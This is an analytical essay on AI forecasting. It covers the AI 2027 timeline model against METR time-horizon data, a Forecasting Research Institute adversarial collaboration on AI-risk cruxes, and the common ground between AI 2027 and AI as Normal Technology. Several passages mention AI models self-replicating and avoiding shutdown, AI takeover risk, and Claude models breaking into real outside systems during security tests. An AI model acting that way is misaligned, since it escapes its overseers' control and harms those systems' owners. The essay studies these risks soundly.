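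The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods in December. It ties the time horizon to effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, instead of to the calendar. It keeps the superexponential curve but now gives r a range of values, with a median of 0.92. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, in significant part because it projects less help from AI before then.

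Events in 2026 have given more support to the premise the project weakened. By the middle of the year, the project judged that the world was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic and attributed mostly to AI is several months ahead of the scenario. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, so these developments are a reason to take the feedback seriously, but not to treat its size as known.

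### The curve against METR's measurements

People began comparing the curve with new models within months. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the superexponential model, because a graph in AI 2027 showed a horizon of four hours by the end of the year.

Titotal pointed out that the graph didn't come from the model's simulations, and that its caption described doublings that got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model. With the supplement's central values and no help from AI in research, the superexponential curve reaches about 78 minutes by the end of 2025 and constant doublings reach about 70, a difference too small for any measurement at the time to detect.

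The curves separate later. In March 2025 the best model's 50% horizon was about one hour, and METR's update came out 20 months later. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicts a horizon of 22 hours by then, and the superexponential curve predicts 48 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is closer to the constant-doubling prediction.

The comparison is weak, though, because METR changed its tasks. METR's February progress report (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, so they could hardly distinguish between the best new models. Cotra reports that when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A smaller revision in January 2026 had made little difference, as most of the new estimates for 14 models fell within the old margins of error. The November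 update added much longer tasks, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures were measured on different sets of tasks. If the systematic error is as large as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true value of the 27-hour figure lies between 12 and 62 hours, which is consistent with both predictions.

Kinniment and colleagues also report a pace of about one doubling every 3.6 months, which avoids some of the problems with the level. The pace alone can't distinguish the two curve shapes, because both average 3.6 months per doubling over the whole period. On the superexponential curve, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months at the start to 2.5 in month 20, while on the other it stays constant. Either curve would have turned one hour into about 47 hours, not 27, which is another sign that results on the old and new tasks aren't fully comparable.

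The better test is whether the pace is still increasing. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days (3.6 months). METR found the same pace in November. Doubling times therefore fell through 2025 and then seem to have stayed level for most of 2026, whereas the superexponential curve would have shortened them from about 3.5 months to 2.5 over that period.

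This looks slightly more like a switch to a faster exponential than a curve heading for infinity. Both estimates average over models released at different times, so a recent acceleration would take a while to appear. ErnestScribbler also suggests that the chart may understate recent growth, because more skilled people may have done the longer tasks and made them look shorter than they are. Nobody outside METR can test this. The measurements are evidence against the old seven-month doubling continuing. So far, they are also evidence against the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly.

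### Changing one number at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis sets every input to a central value, then changes one input at a time while holding the others fixed, and records how much the answer changes. Inputs that barely change the answer need no further argument, and the rest may be load-bearing assumptions.

The formula is simple enough to do this by hand. The table starts from a horizon of one hour, a first doubling of 4.5 months and r = 0.9. It gives the time to reach a horizon of 167 hours and, for comparison, the time to reach the 20,000 hours, or ten working years, that Lifland requires. The first doubling varies over the forecasters' own range, and the starting horizon varies by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction. The range for r runs from the 15% shrinkage in the caption to no shrinkage.

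| Input changed | Range | Months to 167 hours | Months to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 | 35 |
| Starting horizon | 2.3 hours down to 26 minutes | 22 to 27 | 34 to 36 |
| First doubling | 2.5 to 9 months | 14 to 49 | 19 to 70 |
| r | 0.85 to 1 | 21 to 33 | 27 to 64 |

The length of the first doubling, which the forecasters had given a wide range, matters most in both columns. The value of r comes second, and the starting horizon hardly matters. The effect of r depends on how far away the target is. Replacing the superexponential curve with constant doublings delays a target of one working month by nine months, which wouldn't change many plans, and a target of ten working years by 29 months. Titotal was right that r needed a range and a better defence, but the claim that r drove the forecast is much truer of Lifland's version than of Jurkovic's.

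The same exercise explains why the first method gave both forecasters a median of 2027, even though they disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. From the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes, the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's requirement after 29 months and Lifland's after 37. With a constant doubling time, reaching them takes 45 and 73 months. The superexponential curve therefore shrinks the gap between the two forecasts from 28 months to 8, and a reader who compared only the medians would have thought that the forecasters agreed.

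Changing one input at a time assumes that the inputs are independent, and the nanosecond test showed that here they may not be. If the ease of doubling depends on capability, then lowering the starting horizon while keeping the same first doubling time produces a scenario that the forecasters don't believe in. A careful analyst would change related inputs together. They would also check the ranges, because an input can seem unimportant if its range is too narrow.

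### Premises that no setting changes

Some of the model's assumptions don't appear as numbers in its code. Lifland and Jurkovic say they assume no catastrophe, no serious disruption to supply chains and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. This is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question. But an official deciding whether to slow AI down can't read the result as a forecast of what will happen, because the model assumes governments won't slow it down.

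Using time horizon as the measure of progress is a larger premise. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists the narrow range of tasks behind the chart as an important limitation. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the original AI 2027 curve was 111 times as high as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 114 times as high as Google's. These ratios suggest that a horizon on METR's tasks and a horizon in a real job are different quantities. They don't show that the scenario was wrong by a factor of 100, because the companies chose how to measure their internal work, which may also be harder to score than METR's tasks.

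Lifland saw this problem and tried to account for it in the model. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised that to ten years on METR's tasks, partly because those tasks come with clear feedback and because the people METR timed weren't the best experts. This twentyfold allowance adds less than five months to the forecast on the superexponential curve, compared with more than 19 months if the doubling time were constant.

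A longer allowance would not have helped much either, because the curve reaches every finite horizon by month 45. If the missing ability is something like judging which result matters, and it doesn't improve along with the length of coding tasks, then no horizon on METR's scale can serve as a proxy for it, and even changing every number in the code would not reveal the problem.

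## An attempt to find what divides experts on AI risk

Most estimates of the risk from AI are bare numbers, so a critic has no inputs to change, as they would with AI 2027's timeline model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

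The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The organisers picked eleven "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed,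 the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

Every participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. The organisers mainly wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030. From about 250 ideas, they chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each to answer.

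The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list, although people can repeat an argument without understanding it well. It is also not unusual for opponents to finish such a project with their views unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

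### How to score a crux

A good crux for one forecaster has a reasonable chance of going either way and would change their estimate noticeably. The institute combines these two qualities in a score called the value of information. Let C be the crux event and U the catastrophe. The score is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where P(U|C) is the chance of catastrophe if the event happens, and

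D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how much accuracy a forecaster gains by moving from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, if q is right. It uses logarithms (to base 10 here) because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Scores are easier to compare between people as percentages of the highest possible score, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

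Suppose two forecasters, A and B, are considering the same crux.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 40% | 2% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 35% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe overall | 20% | about 1% |

The last row follows from the others. For A, it is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. The value of information is 0.020 for A and 0.004 for B, so A expects to learn about five times as much. But B starts with much less uncertainty, and the answer would resolve 17% of it, compared with 9% of A's.

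The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. A and B are 19 points apart now. They would be 15 points apart if the event happened and 9.4 if it didn't. To average those two gaps, the institute needs a single probability for the event, so it takes the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds. A's odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 and B's are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. The square root of their product is 0.117, which corresponds to a probability of 10.4%. The expected gap is therefore 0.104 × 15 + 0.896 × 9.4, or about 10 points, which is 47% smaller than the current gap. The institute's own score measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 58%.

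About half the gap remains because B thinks the event is unlikely and also thinks catastrophe is unlikely whether or not the event happens. Learning whether it happens settles only the first disagreement. If B accepted A's 40% probability for the event and kept the other numbers, B's overall estimate would rise to 8.4%, still less than half of A's. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a similar exercise, in which you take another person's way of breaking down a question and fill in your own probabilities.

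Someone with a very low estimate must also think they are unlikely to raise it much. If their estimate is 0.1%, they can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1%.

### What the best questions could settle

None of the real cruxes came close to this invented one. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The concerned group's median probability was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

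Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of the pair with the median score, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%. If METR reported these abilities, the gap would widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on balance they could expect the gap to shrink by about 5% on the logarithmic scale. The report gives this as 1.2 points, though averaging the two gaps directly gives about 1.0.

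The same figures show that little of the dispute was about whether the crux event would happen. The sceptic gave it a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%. If the concerned participant had adopted the sceptic's 15%, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have fallen only to about 21%.

Other questions mattered to only one group. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. Some popular topics in AI policy, including American economic growth above 4% a year and a law requiring tests before release, had no informational value for the median member of either group.

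A more revealing question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every sceptic. But ten of the 22 participants saw such growth as a sign of higher risk, eight saw it as a sign of lower risk, and four saw no connection. One concerned participant reasoned that AI powerful enough to produce that growth would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Another pointed out that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a positive answer would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. The two had made different unstated assumptions about the same event, so debating whether explosive growth will happen can't settle much about risk until people agree on what it would mean.

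The institute's second method, conditional trees, uses interviews to find better questions. An interviewer asks for an estimate of the final outcome, then for an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The interviewer can then suppose that the event has happened and ask for the next one, building a branching tree. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters to score them.

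They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. The comparison somewhat favors the interview method, because the forecasting sites weren't trying to find questions that shed light on extinction. Even the best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and drawing a feeble response, captured only 6.3% of the maximum value.

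One good question about events before 2030 can explain about 5% of the disagreement over AI risk between a typical pair of participants. The organisers didn't ask how people would react if several events happened together, so nobody knows how much the whole list could explain. Still, other attempts have also failed to find a strong near-term crux, most notably a 2025 workshop between the AI 2027 team and the team behind a rival essay.

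The scores are also unreliable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would put the chance of catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour on a more detailed version, the median concerned participant said 17%, so the disasters now slightly lowered the estimate instead of raising it. People may also misjudge how they would react. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

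### Two explanations for the remaining gap

One explanation is that the two groups expect similar trouble at different times. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

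Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

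Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The groups' estimates are close in the last row, at 40% and 30% for a bad outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the sceptics' long-run worry one of the project's most thought-provoking conclusions.

The table supports the timing explanation for harm in general, but much less clearly for extinction. For the period before 2100, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, while the median sceptic gave about 0.02%. The sceptics' 7.6% consists almost entirely of milder outcomes, such as a surveillance state that makes people miserable. The survey didn't break down the later periods in the same way, so the sceptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 could be mostly extinction or mostly misery. Only if it is mostly extinction do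 the two groups agree about the danger and differ about its date.

The other explanation is that each group puts the burden of proof on the other. Both accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Sceptics think it is the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades, while concerned participants think it is the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

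People rarely state whether they assume extinction or survival is the outcome that requires a list of conditions, but this assumption has a large effect on their risk estimates. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Both calculations are valid if their lists are complete and their probabilities are right.

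The cruxes about other people's opinions fit this explanation, because each group expected to learn most from people who already reasoned as it did. One crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

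To move from 0.1% to the concerned group's initial estimate of 25%, a sceptic would have to multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 330. The METR finding would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by 10, so it would take two or three independent findings of that strength. This suggests that evidence could bring the groups together, but that it would have to be far stronger than anything they expect by 2030. However, Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure these worldviews directly. They inferred them from what participants wrote and said, and a belief that AI will develop slowly could itself be a reason for a low starting estimate.

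CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* raises the possibility that some of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants comes from how they turn uncertainty into a number, which the collaboration didn't test. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability can't express this. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you can't see, the chance of a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Two people who know the same things about the die could still report different numbers, if one counts only the side known to have a star and the other also counts the three that might.

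### What has happened to the forecasts since

The sceptics underestimated near-term progress in AI capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given benchmark results that later occurred only a 9.7% chance, and that the experts had also greatly underestimated progress. This is a reason to trust the sceptics less on timing, but it has less bearing on whether powerful AI would be dangerous, since both groups already expected powerful AI this century.

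The institute has since surveyed a wider range of technical and non-technical experts. In one question, respondents chose among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". This assumed that progress would at least match the slow scenario. Respondents who expected less had no way to say so, and readers who saw only the totals couldn't tell how many of them there were.

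One of the 2023 cruxes is clearly out of date. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open Hilbert problems or one of the open Millennium Prize problems. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance and concerned participants 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, which its AI agents found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By the participants' own scores, this should hardly affect the debate about risk, because the question had no value for the median sceptic and only 0.3% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant.

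The crux about the five alignment researchers is still unresolved, but one of them, Paul Christiano, has given no sign of becoming less worried. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe, and three of the other four researchers could still halve their estimates. If they don't, the disagreement will grow, because the concerned group's median estimate would rise to about 32% while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

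Recent security incidents bear on two other cruxes without settling either. One was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, and autonomous hacking counted as power-seeking. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so it is debatable whether they acted autonomously in the sense the question intended. For the answer to be yes, the developer must also try to disable the model because of what it did. The incidents fall further short of the METR crux, since breaking into a system doesn't show that a model can replicate itself and resist being shut down.

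Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. People who expect dangerous AI tend to picture an alarming version of a crux event, while people who don't expect it picture one that only technically meets the question's criteria. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a question's wording, and even on its answer, but still disagree about whether the event they had in mind has happened.

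## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: what their authors agreed on

The 2025 workshop that failed to find a strong near-term crux brought together people from the two best-known accounts of AI's future, AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight Institute published the second, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two weeks after AI 2027 came out. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how the columnist Ezra Klein used the pair to represent two visions of the next few years. In November 2025, authors from both sides published eleven points they agreed on, and events have since tested several of them.

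### Where the limits on AI lie

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI changes society through a long process with four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention yields new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the broader process by which use spreads, and it can require new laws, norms and ways of running a firm. AI helps or harms people when they use it, so a sudden jump in invention need not cause a sudden jump in diffusion.

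"AI as Normal Technology" relies mostly on historical evidence. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. With self-driving cars, the delay came earlier, during development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driving software also improves with practice, but its mistakes can kill people, so the process has taken more than two decades.

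*AI as Normal Technology* depends on the assumption that most of these limits lie outside the AI system, where a better system can't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't treat news about capabilities as a test of their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that people shouldn't adopt their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

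AI 2027 describes a different chain, in which AI companies automate coding and then the rest of their research, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and the resulting superintelligence removes the outside obstacles. Scott Alexander defended this picture in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, whatever the most cautious ones do. A hospital may spend years approving a tool, but an AI company faces little regulation and already uses its own latest models. A company with superintelligence could then use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

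Both sides therefore think AI matters when somebody uses it, but they picture different users. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about hospitals, law firms and factories, while Alexander focuses first on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The plan for outside auditors, which included tests before release, also made an unstated choice about which users to consider.

### A failed search for disagreement

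CSET hosted the workshop in July 2025. The attendees included Kapoor, AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a common text from conversations there and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

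The first two agreements depend on what "strong AGI" means. The authors acknowledge that the phrase had caused substantial confusion because people meant different things by it. They settled on something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

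A little arithmetic shows how much of the quarrel this removes. Let S be the event that someone develops and deploys strong AGI by 2035, and let N be the event that AI stops behaving like a normal technology by then. The chance of N is

P(N) = P(S) × P(N|S) + P(not S) × P(N|not S)

Together, the two statements imply that AI will almost certainly stop being a normal technology if strong AGI is developed soon, and will almost certainly remain one otherwise. The probability that AI stops being normal is therefore roughly the probability that strong AGI is developed soon, and the dispute about the nature of AI reduces to a dispute about that probability. Kokotajlo's median date for the development of strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, so each gave at least an even chance of someone developing it by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number but didn't expect it any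 time soon.

Whether strong AGI arrives is thus a nearly perfect crux, except that nobody learns the answer until it happens. The two sides also agree less than they seem to, because the condition is that strong AGI be "developed and deployed". AI 2027 treats development as the hard part, since the company that builds strong AGI will put it to work at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think deployment is a large part of the difficulty. They also doubt that anyone can develop such a system in a laboratory at all, because they think AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable. If strong AGI arrived slowly that way, their framework might still apply, so the statement needs the words "within the next decade".

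The Asterisk essay doesn't define "normal", and it calls AI "*a* normal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in their guide two months earlier that they had deliberately avoided that phrase and weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the label as a rhetorical move. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to signal an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

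All five authors also expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, and that it would prove at least as big a deal as the internet.

The other six points of agreement concern policy. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Current systems shouldn't control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers. Governments should hire people who understand the technology. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but rapid, secret improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

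### The shared forecasts a year later

The authors were most clearly wrong about science. They all expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs, and that "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". Ten months after the essay appeared, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem that about 10,000 agents had produced. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

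How badly the forecast failed depends partly on what "independently" means. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes an announcement of the Riemann proof by someone who found it "working with Claude", so a person had some part in it. The credit for Navier–Stokes is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The December result is the hardest to reconcile with the forecast. It was about as independent as a discovery can be once someone has posed the question, since an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers only confirmed it.

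The other way to avoid the conclusion is to define "science" narrowly. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematical work has always been human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are what the work leaves behind. By that standard, a machine that produces proofs hasn't yet done what mathematicians do. But Collas was writing about the purpose of mathematics, and few people who read the forecast in 2025 would have thought that solving a Millennium problem didn't count as science.

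Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, rejects such attempts to rescue a forecast. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems was a sign that it was time to panic. He compares the habit of choosing a new test after each success to a shell game. Narayanan and Kapoor had already defended the habit in their Knight Institute essay, which compares AI research to mountaineering in which each summit turns out to be a false one. Researchers solve a benchmark, discover what it failed to measure and build another. That is a fair account of benchmarks, but it doesn't justify changing the test for a forecast that was already written down. On a plain reading, this forecast failed more than two years before its date.

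The reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's half of the forecast has held up better. In April 2025 they argued that AI would struggle to produce new scientific and social knowledge because doing so would probably require experiments on people or organisations, which society limits. Mathematics doesn't need such experiments, and a computer can check a proof, so their theory predicts that AI will meet the least resistance there. The results therefore don't refute the theory, but the joint sentence about science made no exception for mathematics.

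A second shared premise is in doubt. The authors agreed that, before strong AGI, automating part of AI research would speed up the research overall "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had about doubled. The essay set no threshold for "dramatically", so it's unclear whether a doubling contradicts it. They also wrote that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods, which is hard to reconcile with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

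The benchmark forecast looks right so far. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several prominent tests that have needed successors within two years, and the successors are already nearing their own limits. One of the tests the joint essay named is Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines. The best score on the full set was 8% when its makers described it in early 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

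But this success gives neither side a reason to change its mind, because they had agreed on the scores and disagreed about what the scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks measure the wrong thing and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller. The more specific version of the forecast is only that it is "possible" for AI to saturate every test on a long list by 2027 or 2028, so no result could prove it wrong.

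Some evidence also supports the expectation that AI would still have trouble with simple tasks. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it lost track of where it had stored some credentials, and a person had to step in. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The project cost $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and $975 on checking whether Apple had finished its review. One app is weak evidence, but a system that can write and publish software while failing in these ways is close to what both sides described.

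Like Mason and Mitroff's opposed groups, the two sides checked each other's claims only where they differed, because the workshop was looking for disagreements. A shared belief had also gone unchallenged in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, where both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. Many other people thought so too. A Quanta Magazine reporter who began looking into AI and mathematics in late 2025 expected to find niche uses, and wrote that the scale of the change became clearer only over the summer of 2026.

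Shared forecasts also don't show how firmly each side holds them. Narayanan and Kapoor were confident that early 2029 would look much like 2025. AI 2027's authors agreed "only barely", since they thought a much faster future was plausible. The essay states this difference openly, but quoting the shared sentence alone omits it. A joint text would be easier to test if each signatory attached a probability.

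### Whether the two sides can understand each other

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that exchanging arguments can achieve much. In their guide, as in their original essay, they describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values. These parts support one another, so a claim that is nearly a tautology in one worldview can look absurd from another. They think it is hard to build a middle position from pieces of both worldviews because the result may contradict itself. They also think that if they are wrong, their whole worldview is probably wrong.

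Their main example is Alexander's reply, in which they say he mostly talks past them and misidentifies their cruxes. He was answering the essay that first set out their worldview, so his reply is a good test of how well the two sides understand each other.

Alexander calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the key point of disagreement, and is puzzled that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as "something of a sideshow". They reply that it isn't a crux for them, because no improvement in a system's design can overcome limits outside the system. But in a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. That makes it a crux in the ordinary sense, since it would make them doubt their thesis, so Alexander understood their position on this point better than they acknowledged.

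The dispute over human ability further supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In "AI as Normal Technology", they had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple software. Alexander answered that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. They found this baffling, because they had devoted a section of their essay to arguing that human ability comes more from tools and knowledge than from biology.

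Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is fair, but it leaves out half of Alexander's reply. He also acknowledges that they chose teams with tools as the standard, and asks whether, in 1980, they would have put the ceiling at the level of professional pundits. That objection applies under either theory of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the ceiling can rise and that AI tools will help people rise with it. A forecasting tournament could settle the remaining question of whether AI alone will clearly beat a trained team using software.

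The bundling is easiest to see in how the two sides use figures. Alexander argues that AI is spreading fast through medicine, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it isn't, citing an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The questions in the two surveys probably differed, and neither side seems to have checked this before treating its own figure as typical.

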